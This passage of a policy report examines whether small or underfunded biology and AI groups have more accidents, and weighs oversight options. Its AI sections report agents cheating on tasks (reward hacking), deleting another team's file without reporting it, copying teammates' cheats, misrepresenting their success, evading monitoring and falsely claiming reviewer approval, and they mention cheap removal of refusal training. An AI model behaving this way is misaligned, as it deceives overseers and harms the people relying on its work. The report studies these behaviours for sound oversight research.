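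Outside funders paid for much of the shared work. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation supported the codes and the advice service through the Wilson Center. Open Philanthropy funded the 2019 training camp and work on best practices, which led to a 250-page biosafety handbook in 2020. The AXA Research Fund, an insurer's charitable programme, paid for JOGL's small grants. These one-off projects were useful, but new members still need training after the grants end.

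Membership fees are unlikely to fill the funding gap. A laboratory with 50 members each paying $100 a month would take in $60,000 a year, and would have to cover rent, supplies, waste disposal and insurance before it could pay anyone to oversee safety. Start-ups often pay higher fees, but some British organisers found that they took up volunteers' time and did little to train others. The model looks cheap mainly because biosafety professionals and organisers worked without pay.

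### What happens if the barriers fall

One argument made in 2026 is that this good record depended on barriers that are weakening. Free courses, chatbots and experienced members can help a newcomer learn techniques that once required a degree. Second-hand and 3D-printed equipment has made a home laboratory cheaper, and in 2026 the authorities discovered an illegal one in a Las Vegas house. As more people without scientific training take part, a smaller share of participants will have learned safe habits at a university. The argument includes a comparison with personal computing, which spread from trained staff in institutions to millions of people who had never learned about security. Governments could respond to computer viruses after they appeared, but they can't recall a living organism that has started to spread.

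Amateur biologists would probably reply that they have heard such warnings before. A 2012 article in *The Atlantic* described a scenario in which anonymous biohackers design a virus to kill the American president in 2016. The predicted attacks didn't happen, and practitioners still say laboratory skills are slow to learn. The 2025 trial of novices with chatbots partly supports them, though it tested older models. Amateur biologists could also argue that newcomers learn safe habits best in a community laboratory, and that heavy regulation would drive people to work in secret.

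This is a good argument for keeping community laboratories open, but it depends on newcomers still needing them. One Canadian practitioner told Eireiner that stricter gatekeeping was unnecessary because people had to work with the community to succeed. That may become less true. Amino Labs, a Canadian company that sells educational kits with harmless bacteria, advertises that its kits remove the need for a skilled mentor ("let the kits be your mentors!"). The kits pose little danger, but if beginners can learn from kits and chatbots at home, fewer of them will meet an experienced member who might notice a dangerous project and object.

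## Do small or poorly funded groups have more accidents?

Laboratory and AI incident records can't yet show whether small groups have more accidents than large ones, because they usually leave out the size of the organisation, the amount of work it does, or both. There is better evidence that losing money can make an organisation less safe, but it comes from airlines and other established companies, which are very different from a volunteer collective or a university lab.

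People who worry about under-resourced groups often combine three claims: that small organisations have more accidents than large ones, that university laboratories have more than company laboratories, and that an organisation has more accidents after it loses money. Evidence for one claim isn't necessarily evidence for another, because a start-up is small but belongs to industry, and a famous university is academic but rich.

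All three claims are about incident rates, the number of incidents divided by a measure of activity such as workers or hours worked. A large university will have more accidents in total than a three-person company because more people work there.

| Claim | Data needed to test it |
|---|---|
| Small organisations have more accidents | Incidents and hours worked at organisations of different sizes that do similar work |
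| Universities have more accidents than companies | Incidents and hours worked in both sectors, for similar organisms and tasks |
| Losing money raises an organisation's accident rate | The same organisation's rate before and after the loss, and the rate at similar organisations that lost nothing |

### How under-reporting can reverse a comparison

Even a perfect measure of activity won't make accident rates comparable if one group reports a much smaller share of its accidents than another. Suppose a large sector has 10 incidents a year per 100 workers and reports 80% of them, while a small sector has 15 and reports only 30%. The large sector would report 8 incidents per 100 workers and the small sector 4.5, so the small sector would look safer despite having more accidents per worker.

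| | Large sector | Small sector |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents per 100 workers | 10 | 15 |
| Share reported | 80% | 30% |
| Recorded incidents per 100 workers | 8 | 4.5 |

The small sector is 50% more dangerous, but the official figures make it look almost twice as safe. It would look safer whenever it reported less than about 53% of its incidents (8 ÷ 15). If a training campaign raised its reporting to 60%, its recorded rate would double to 9 without anyone becoming more careless.

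Small groups have reasons to report fewer of their accidents. A university biosafety officer files reports as part of the job, but at a tiny company the person who would file the report may be the one who caused the accident. Many small groups also have no legal duty to report, as the earlier comparison of biosafety rules showed.

American workplace statistics suggest that small workplaces underreport injuries. The smallest workplaces report fewer non-fatal injuries per worker than medium-sized ones, yet a 2006 RAND study led by John Mendeloff found that small workplaces had higher death rates than large ones. Deaths are much harder to leave unreported than minor injuries. These figures cover every kind of workplace, so they don't establish whether small laboratories underreport, but they are a good reason to distrust a low injury count from a small organisation.

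Universities have the same problem. In a 2020 review for *Nature Chemistry*, Dana Ménard and John Trant concluded that research on academic laboratory safety was underdeveloped and that nobody had gathered much of the necessary data. They cited surveys in which a quarter or more of laboratory workers had been in an accident that their supervisor never heard about. The review mainly shows how little was known about accident rates in academic chemistry, let alone about how they compared with rates in industry.

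### Canada's record by sector

Canada has one of the few national systems that count laboratory exposures to a wide range of pathogens. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposure incidents affecting 132 people in 2024. One person had a confirmed infection and two had suspected ones. With 1,052 active licences, the rate was 67.5 incidents per 1,000 licences, compared with 55.5 for 2016 to 2023.

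The increase wasn't statistically significant. It may also have come partly from better reporting, because the Public Health Agency of Canada had been running courses, webinars and inspections to explain what laboratories should report.

The agency divides its figures by sector. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) adds details about the 1,058 people affected between 2016 and 2024. The table combines data from both publications. Its infection column includes people with suspected infections and people whose blood tests showed an immune response.

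| Sector | Mean incidents per 1,000 licences, 2016–2023 | People affected, 2016–2024 | People infected, 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government public health | 165.3 | 124 | 4 (3.2%) |
| Government veterinary | 123.7 | 24 | 3 (12.5%) |
| Academic | 106.9 | 193 | 13 (6.7%) |
| Hospital | 106.5 | 596 | 11 (1.8%) |
| Private industry | 11.5 | 100 | 4 (4.0%) |

Academic laboratories had about nine times as many incidents per licence as private ones. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts for 2023, when the gap was even wider. Universities held 216 licences and had 32 incidents, a rate of 148 per 1,000 licences. Private facilities held 533 licences and had 4 incidents, a rate of 7.5. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since even ten private incidents would have left the private rate below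 20.

But a licence can cover a handful of people or a large department, and the agency doesn't collect workforce sizes. If, to use invented figures, the average academic licence covered 100 workers and the average private one covered 10, the long-run rates would be 1.07 incidents per 1,000 academic workers and 1.15 per 1,000 private ones, and the ninefold gap would disappear. The true ratio of workforce sizes could be smaller or larger. The sectors also do different work. For example, academic laboratories do much more research on live animals, and many hospital exposures happen when a technician opens a patient's sample without knowing which pathogen is in it.

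Academic laboratories accounted for 18% of the people affected but 36% of those infected. Their accidents may be more dangerous, or they may report fewer harmless exposures, because an infection is harder to overlook than a splash that makes nobody ill. Hospitals may list everyone who was in the room. One hospital incident in 2023 affected 11 people. Tran and colleagues warn against treating such proportions as measures of occupational risk, since they have no information about unaffected workers.

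Inexperience could still be a problem in universities. Students made up about 45% of the people affected in academic laboratories, and the students affected in 2024 had a median of zero years of laboratory experience. Problems with protective equipment were much more common among people affected in academic and veterinary laboratories than among those affected in private and public health ones. But students might be over-represented simply because they do most of the laboratory work in universities.

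Private companies may also have more accidents than they report. Their 2024 incidents affected an average of four people each, the highest figure for any sector. This could be because companies report mainly their larger accidents, but with so few incidents it could easily be a coincidence. Under-reporting does occur somewhere in the Canadian system, since an on-site inspection in 2023 uncovered unreported exposure incidents from as far back as 2016.

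Canada's surveillance system has a category for do-it-yourself biology, but Tran and colleagues leave it out when they identify the sectors with the lowest rates. The system also has no workforce figures, so it can't distinguish a small start-up from a large drug company. Its data are therefore weak evidence about universities and industry, and hardly any about small groups.

### Releases of the most dangerous agents

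The United States keeps similar records for select agents. Laboratories must report a "release", meaning a worker was exposed or an agent got past the primary containment barriers. The Federal Select Agent Program received 273 release reports in 2024. Registered laboratories sent 83 of them. The other 190 came from unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that discovered a select agent in a patient's sample.

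The number of reports doesn't show whether unregistered laboratories are more dangerous than registered ones, because we can calculate a rate only for the registered group. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to work with select agents, so registered laboratories made about 9.3 reports per 1,000 approved people. The annual report doesn't count the hospital and diagnostic workers who might handle an infected sample, and there could be a great many of them.

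The two groups also appear to report different kinds of event. The programme judged that 42 of the 273 releases posed minimal or no risk of exposing anyone, and its breakdown implies that all 42 came from registered laboratories. If so, about half of the registered laboratories' reports concerned events that probably harmed nobody, while every report from an unregistered laboratory involved an exposure. Registered laboratories have trained staff and regular inspections, so they are more likely to notice and report a minor failure. An unregistered laboratory may not think to report anything until it learns that someone has handled a dangerous agent.

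The American programme publishes one of the figures missing from Canada's, the number of approved people by type of institution. It counts 3,517 approvals at academic laboratories and 1,221 at commercial ones. The release section of its 2024 report does not break down releases in the same way. If it did, outsiders could calculate a rate per person for universities and companies.

Accident rates per institution can mislead because institutions differ in size. In the same figures, federal government laboratories had an average of about 90 approved people and commercial ones about 30. If both had the same accident rate per person, a federal laboratory would have about three times as many accidents, and would look much less safe when accidents are counted per laboratory or licence.

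According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, American laboratories submitted 639 release reports between 2004 and 2010, and 11 of them involved infections. At that rate, we would expect four or five infections among the 273 releases in 2024, but there were none. Laboratories may have become safer, or they may now report more trivial releases. The totals alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

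An official record can also leave out a serious accident because of how it defines accidents. The programme says that since it began in 2003, no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory. In 2009, a University of Chicago researcher died after a laboratory infection with plague bacteria, and about 90 colleagues and other contacts received preventive antibiotics. His death doesn't contradict the programme's statement because the strain was a weakened one that the select agent rules exempted.

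### Infections and escapes in published reports

A 2024 review in *The Lancet Microbe*, led by Stuart Blacksell, searched published reports of laboratory infections and escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021. It found 309 cases, eight of them fatal, involving 51 pathogens, and attributed 69.3% of the cases to procedural errors. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* summarises the results.

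The cases include SARS infections that began in high-containment laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China in 2003 and 2004. These were state laboratories with specialised facilities, so a small budget was not the obvious cause. The accidents show that well-resourced laboratories can fail. But these laboratories were among the few places that kept the SARS virus, so their accidents are not evidence of how often small laboratories fail.

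The review can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many people worked with these pathogens worldwide over the 22 years. It also includes only cases that somebody wrote about. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* explains that published lists are incomplete partly because the case studies behind them rely on self-reporting. A hospital doctor may write up an unusual infection for a medical journal, while a start-up that sterilises a contaminated bench has no reason to publish the incident.

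The high share of procedural errors isn't evidence that money is unimportant either. A technician may skip a step because she is careless, because nobody trained her, or because her laboratory has cut its staff and she is doing two jobs. Investigators could record all three as procedural errors. Canadian laboratories can list several root causes for one incident. In 2024, they cited human factors such as mistakes or cut corners in 62% of incidents, training in 32%, and management or oversight in 28%. They have no separate category for lack of money.

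### Does losing money make an organisation less safe?

Safety measures cost money now and prevent losses that might never happen, so they are tempting to cut when cash runs short. But a struggling organisation might be more careful, because a serious accident could bankrupt it. Economists have tested these possibilities in other industries, where accident and financial records are much better.

Nancy Rose's 1990 paper *Profitability and Product Quality* covers 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents and incidents afterwards, particularly the smaller carriers. Rose compared safety with earlier profits, so the accidents couldn't have caused the low profits. She also allowed for lasting differences between airlines and for how much they flew.

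The overall effect was modest, and Rose's method couldn't rule out every other explanation. For example, bad managers might lose money one year and neglect maintenance the next. Still, her finding about smaller carriers is the closest thing in these studies to evidence that small organisations handle financial trouble worse, although her "smaller" airlines were large scheduled carriers by most standards.

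Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) came closer to isolating the effect of money. It used official injury records from American workplaces and found that companies with more debt had higher injury rates. That could be because dangerous industries borrow more, or because having many injuries puts companies in debt. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed how much cash a company had for reasons unrelated to its safety.

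One such event was a 2004 tax law that temporarily let American multinationals bring foreign profits home at a much lower tax rate. It gave companies with large profits abroad sudden access to cash that similar companies lacked. If their injury rates then fell by more than the other companies' rates, the extra cash is a plausible cause. Cohn and Wardlaw found that injury rates fell after companies gained cash and rose after they lost it. They also found that injuries substantially reduced a company's value, which suggests that cutting safety was not simply a sound way to save money.

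This is the strongest evidence for the third claim, that losing money raises an organisation's own accident rate. But it covers publicly listed companies, and workplace injuries are much more frequent than disasters. A company short of cash may delay repairing a machine guard without becoming more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) provides an important counterexample. When American states restructured their electricity markets, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices, but the new owners had to compete for revenue, and critics feared that they would neglect safety.

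Hausman compared the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at reactors that weren't sold. In an invented example, unplanned shutdowns fall from 1.5 a year to 0.9 at sold reactors and from 1.4 to 1.0 at the others. Shutdowns fell by 0.6 at the sold reactors, but 0.4 of that probably reflects changes across the industry, so the estimated effect of the sale is 0.2 fewer shutdowns a year. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales.

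Hausman found no decline in safety after the sales, and some measures improved. One likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so the new owners had a strong incentive to avoid the faults that cause shutdowns. Federal inspectors are also permanently based at every American nuclear plant. Her measures couldn't directly capture the risk of a very rare meltdown, but they covered many of the warning signs.

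The three studies are compatible because Rose's study and Cohn and Wardlaw's study examined organisations that had less money, while Hausman's examined organisations under more pressure to make money. Commercial pressure may do little harm when accidents cost the owner money and inspectors are watching, but organisations without cash find it harder to keep spending on safety.

Small AI groups may have a weaker incentive to be careful than any of these companies. An airline loses its aircraft and passengers in a crash, and a factory has to replace an injured worker. A group that publishes an untested model may lose nothing if a stranger uses it to hurt people. If the group is also running out of money, it may think it can't afford a month of testing before release. This is a reasonable inference from the economics, but none of the three studies tested it.

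### The research funding cuts of 2025 and 2026

Recent American funding cuts could allow a more direct test of whether poorly funded laboratories have more accidents. According to the Pandora Report (2025), a biosecurity newsletter, the Government Accountability Office concluded that the National Institutes of Health had illegally frozen 1,800 research grants, involving $8 billion that Congress had approved. Officials also cancelled existing grants and awarded fewer new ones.

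These figures describe lost funding and don't measure its effect on safety. The Canadian and American accident figures above stop at 2024, before the cuts. In 2025, when the two departments that run the Federal Select Agent Program also had a lapse in funding, the program still issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026). That is mildly reassuring about the inspectors, but it doesn't show how many accidents laboratories had.

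A researcher could compare laboratories that lost grants with similar ones that kept them, much as Hausman compared reactors. Officials cancelled many of the grants to comply with executive orders. If they chose which grants to cancel for reasons unrelated to laboratory safety, later differences in accident rates would be easier to attribute to the lost money.

Measuring how funding affects safety would require accident rates as well as totals, because laboratories that lose money also do less work. Suppose a laboratory has 100 workers and 10 accidents a year, and after a funding cut it has 60 workers and 8 accidents. The total has fallen by a fifth, which looks like an improvement in safety, but the rate has risen from 10 to 13.3 per 100 workers.

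The cuts could also reduce accident reporting. An institution that lost all its NIH support for genetic engineering would no longer have to report accidents under the NIH Guidelines, so some institutions would disappear from the records just when researchers most wanted to observe them. Others might lose the biosafety officer who filed their reports.

### What AI incident records can show

AI has no equivalent of Canada's laboratory surveillance. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, lists the organisations alleged to have developed and deployed each system. To compare accident rates, a researcher could look up the size of each organisation, but would still need to know how much people had used its systems. Journalists are also much more likely to report a mistake by a Google chatbot than the same mistake by a chatbot from a five-person start-up.

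A newer collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, lists 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents described in public posts on websites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted the posts into categories, and nobody has verified the events. The project classed 121 of the incidents (3.4%) as severe and about 41% as causing no real damage.

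These percentages are shares of the reported incidents, and the project's headline figures don't include how often people used the agents. If one agent has 100 reports from 10 million sessions and another has 10 reports from 10,000, the second has a hundred times as many reports per session. An obscure agent made by a small group could also have no reports at all because hardly anyone uses it.

None of these collections can be used to calculate an accident rate for small AI developers or to compare them with large ones. Individual cases don't help much either. The best-known AI accident of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, involved agents from OpenAI, one of the richest developers in the field. But OpenAI runs far more agents than a university lab does, and the public knows about the attack partly because OpenAI disclosed it.

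### Why wealthy developers' models differ so much

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. One test covers reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task instead of doing it properly. The company tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, calculated how often each model cheated in each scenario, and averaged the results.

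Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A similar mistake in a real company could easily count as an accident.

The table gives some of the results. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

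| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Ample funding doesn't guarantee that a model behaves well. All these developers can afford a large safety team, yet the worst model in the table cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. The rates for Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Google's wealth can't explain that difference, which probably has more to do with how the company trained each model.

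Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also did badly, although not as badly as Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These companies aren't small either, but small groups often build on open-weight models. A start-up that turns one into an agent could inherit its tendency to cheat without knowing about the test. The start-up's accident rate would then depend partly on the original developer's work, as well as on its own staff and budget.

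### Why a test score is not an accident rate

Gray Swan's scenarios give an agent an opportunity to cheat, and many ordinary tasks don't. A rough estimate of how often a model cheats in real use is:

cheating rate in use = share of tasks with an opportunity × chance of cheating when there is one

Suppose one model cheats in 50% of test runs, but its users mostly give it simple jobs, and only 2% of those jobs offer an opportunity to cheat. It would then cheat in 1% of its jobs. A second model cheats in only 5% of test runs, but its users give it difficult jobs with little supervision, and 40% of those offer an opportunity. It would cheat in 2% of its jobs, twice the first model's rate, despite its much better test score. These rates still don't measure accidents, because some cheating does no harm and a person may catch the rest in time.

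The chance of cheating also changes with the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any work by teammates. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

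A single percentage for each model therefore leaves out how a group runs and monitors the model, and accident rates depend on both. A small group that runs one agent at a time might see much less cheating than a large company that runs hundreds together, even if both use the same model. The company might also have better monitoring. A test that gives every model the same scenarios removes these differences, which makes it useful for comparing models.

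Researchers can get closer to a real rate by examining ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, taken from a public dataset and from work at Transluce, a research organisation. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in around 2%. In some cases they falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work.

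Zhang's team searched the records of 8,600 sessions directly, so they could measure how often agents failed without relying on anyone to report a problem. The sessions may not be typical of all coding work, and most of these failures probably caused little damage. But if researchers also knew each organisation's size and funding, they could use the same method to test whether agents misbehave more often in small groups and whether anyone there notices.

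The incident reports that state laws require won't provide that comparison, because small groups don't have to file them. In the earlier invented example, the small sector reported 30% of its incidents. If small AI groups report almost none of theirs, the official figures will make them look almost accident-free.

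## Which forms of oversight could reach small AI groups?

Criminal law, liability law and export controls already apply to small AI groups, and university researchers usually need an ethics board's approval to experiment on people. None of these normally requires a group to find out what its model can do before publishing it. Funders, model-hosting sites and the developers of open-weight models could do more, but each would reach only some groups.

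### Laws that already apply

US federal law makes it a crime to develop a biological agent for use as a weapon, whatever the size of the group. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program while believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. Both offences depend on what people know or intend. A group that publishes a model with hacking skills it never tested for can honestly say it didn't expect anyone to misuse them, so these laws do little to encourage testing.

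Someone harmed by a model could sue its makers for negligence, but would have to find out which model the attacker used and show that its makers were careless and that this caused the harm. Even a successful claimant might recover nothing from a volunteer collective with no insurance or assets. A new EU directive on defective products, due to apply from December 9, 2026, covers software but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a British parliamentary report, describes existing law as patchy and says large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. A start-up that builds on a large company's model may therefore carry a risk that it can't assess.

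Export controls mostly restrict the sale of advanced chips to certain countries, so they rarely affect a British or American lab that rents chips at home. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls provide no way to check who uses a chip after it is sold or whether it has passed through a third country. American export rules also generally exclude published information, so a group that might need a licence to sell a sensitive model privately to a foreign customer usually wouldn't need one to post the same weights publicly.

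University ethics boards were set up to protect research subjects. Training a model on computer code or protein sequences usually involves no human subjects, so a board has nothing to review. When an American board reviews a project, under federal regulations it should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The board could reject a persuasion experiment for deceiving participants, but not ordinarily because a propagandist could later use the method.

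### The Zurich persuasion experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. For some comments, the researchers used a second model to guess the reader's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

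A draft paper reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as comments by ordinary users. The team hadn't randomly assigned people to human or AI replies, so the comparison is rough.

An ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024, called the study exceptionally challenging, and advised the team to justify it better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was good but not binding, and the team went ahead without following all of it. The forum's moderators say the team also switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the team decided not to publish, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews.

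A binding decision and a check halfway through would have fixed much of this, but they wouldn't have led anyone to ask whether the system itself was dangerous. If the team had used consenting, paid volunteers, most ethics boards would probably have approved the study, and the team would have built the same persuasive system.

### Eight ways to extend oversight

| Option | Who acts | What triggers action | Closest practice in biosafety |
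|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-based duties | Regulators and developers | Evidence of a dangerous skill | Risk groups and biosafety levels |
| Research conditions | Funders and universities | An application for money or approval | NIH Guidelines |
| Customer checks | Cloud providers | A new account or a large order | Screening of DNA orders |
| Upload checks | Model-hosting sites | An upload or a complaint | Checks by collections that supply microbes |
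| Built-in safeguards | Developers of open-weight models | A plan to publish weights | Weakened laboratory strains |
| Shared testing and safety staff | Governments and universities | A request, or a funder's condition | Shared biosafety officers |
| Incident reporting | Anyone who builds or runs a model | An accident or near miss | Canada's exposure reports |
| Public defences | Governments, software companies and health services | None, since they protect people all the time | Vaccines and disease surveillance |

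Biosafety is a useful precedent for several of these, but it depends on controlling physical material. In 2004 and 2005 an American company put H2N2 influenza, the strain behind the 1957 pandemic, into test kits that went to thousands of laboratories in 18 countries. When a Canadian laboratory noticed, health authorities contacted the recipients and had the samples destroyed within weeks. The recall worked because the supplier had a list of recipients and few of them would have grown the virus and passed it on. An AI model's weights are a file that anyone can copy without the original publisher knowing, so a recall can't work in the same way.

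### Duties that depend on capability

A legislature could require safeguards for any model with a dangerous capability, however little compute it took to train. This would cover a small biological model or a fine-tuned hacking agent that compute thresholds miss. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes something similar for deciding who may use a model. It would assess each system's capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record, then place the system in the highest of three tiers that any of these indicates. A modest model specialised in biological design could therefore face tight controls. Students could download simple teaching models anonymously, but only vetted organisations could use the most dangerous systems.

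Several proposals copy the idea of biosafety levels. Anthropic loosely based the AI Safety Levels in its 2023 safety policy on them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an unsigned American proposal, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to write a common scale of AI hazards. Each level would require safeguards against weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

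The proposal also takes inspiration from the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories, which depend largely on how much radioactive material a facility holds, an amount inspectors can measure before anything goes wrong. Biologists likewise know an organism's risk group from the illnesses it has caused. A new model has no such history, so its hazard level would have to come from tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in its comments on federal proposals, warns that methods for severe-risk evaluations don't yet exist and that the country lacks a system of certified assessors. Small groups would find it especially hard to run tests that even specialists haven't worked out.

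A cheaper version would assign levels to well-known open-weight models and give anything built on them at least the parent model's level until someone tested it. A start-up could then look up its model's starting level, much as a biosafety committee begins with the parent organism. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, also begins with low-cost evaluations of general capability and early signs of hazardous skills, before any of the measures meant for frontier models.

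Enforcement would remain the main weakness. The November proposal would embed federal examiners only at companies developing the most advanced models, so nobody would check whether a small group had chosen the right level. A law that applied only after a test found a dangerous capability would also give groups a reason not to test. To avoid this, the duty would have to begin earlier, for example when a group decided to release a model it had trained for cybersecurity or biology.

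### Conditions on grants and university approval

Funders have power that ethics boards lack, because they can withhold money before the work starts. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review required researchers to describe an AI project's possible harms to society, and how they would reduce them, before they could receive certain grants. Its panel considered 41 proposals in the first year and often raised the possibility of misuse. In a survey of participating researchers, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

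That is encouraging, although the survey measured researchers' opinions, not accidents prevented, and the respondents had just received grants, which may have made them more favourable. A panel can only consider the plan it is given, and Zurich's researchers changed their method after approval. A funder should therefore also ask about major changes and hold back part of the grant until the team has tested what it built.

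The comparison with biosafety works best for funding conditions, because they require no control over chips or weights. They would not bind groups that don't take the funding, just as a company without NIH money can ignore the NIH Guidelines. The July 2026 federal policy on dangerous biological research also exempts most purely computational work, so an agency wanting to cover biological AI models would need to add its own conditions. Investors and charities could set similar conditions for start-ups and nonprofits, but these would not reach an unpaid collective with no funder.

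### Checks by cloud providers

Cloud providers already collect much of the data a monitoring scheme would need, including the type of chips a customer rents, hours of use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and chip activity, without reading the customer's data. Researchers haven't properly tested whether these classifiers would still work if a customer disguised the training.

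The amount of computing used is a poor trigger for oversight of small groups. The revoked executive order's reporting rule for computing clusters applied above 10^20 operations a second, which would take about 100,000 H100 chips at their theoretical peak. Under one proposal, computing providers would issue warnings as customers' total chip-hours reached set fractions of a legal threshold. If the first warning came at 1% of 10^26 FLOP, a customer would have to use about 690,000 chip-hours to trigger it, whereas fine-tuning s1-32B took seven. Lowering the trigger to seven chip-hours would flag an enormous number of ordinary customers.

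Providers could check the identity of anyone who rents an advanced chip, much as banks already check their customers. These checks wouldn't show what a customer was building, but they would help investigators trace a group after an attack and might deter some people. A group could still buy its own hardware or, as Ansari notes, split its work between providers or countries.

A DNA supplier can do much more than a company renting out chips because it sees the sequence a customer wants. The chip company sees only that somebody is training a model, and can't tell a hacking tool from a medical chatbot without looking at private data. Inference providers, which run models for other people, are in a better position because requests pass through their systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require these companies, along with developers and users,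 to secure the systems they control.

### Checks by model-hosting sites

Most developers who publish a model want people to find it, so a popular hosting site is the obvious place to put it. The site could require developers to name the parent model of every upload and state what tests they have done. For models aimed at sensitive fields, it could have someone review each upload before publishing it, and let only registered users download it.

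In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that an independent developer had fine-tuned on posts from a forum notorious for racist abuse. This stopped further distribution through the site, but people had reportedly downloaded the model more than 1,000 times by then, and copies remained available elsewhere.

Sites that host AI models can check a user before the first download, but anyone who has the file can then copy it without any skill. Collections that supply microbes to laboratories can also check buyers before posting a vial, and their buyers need some skill to grow more of the microbe. Software can recognise an exact copy of a banned model by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint. Toh and Jain also note that public sites host millions of models, so staff can't examine each one. Checking only uploads in risky fields would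 be manageable, but it would depend on developers labelling their models honestly.

### Safeguards before an open-weight release

The developer of an open-weight model can affect everyone who later builds on it, including people no regulator could find. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes five current practices: filtering training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring, access control, and evaluation before deployment. When a developer publishes weights, only the effects of the first two remain in the model. Refusal training is easy to remove. Toh and Jain cite researchers who reversed it in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

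Filtering is harder to reverse because the model never learned the removed material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models without text related to biological threats. The models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of such text, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. At the speed and prices used earlier, that much extra training would cost about $17 to $24, so an attacker's main difficulty might be finding enough suitable text. The models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool.

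Cyberattack skills seem harder to filter out. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, but it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous version, which had scored 33%. Much hacking ability probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot is unlikely to want to remove.

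The lower score also means the model is less useful to defenders, who use the same skills to find flaws in their own systems. Moonshot seems to have accepted a modest loss for a modest benefit. A group that downloads the model could train it on cyberattack material again, much as Righetti's team partly reversed Evo 2's filtering. The safeguard costs a small group nothing and is still worthwhile against careless users and people with little skill.

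Biologists have tried the same approach. In 1976 they introduced χ1776, a crippled strain of *E. coli* that could survive only with nutrients it was unlikely to find outside a laboratory. It made accidents less dangerous even in laboratories with weak procedures, but it was so delicate that researchers found it hard to work with and switched to easier strains once the rules allowed.

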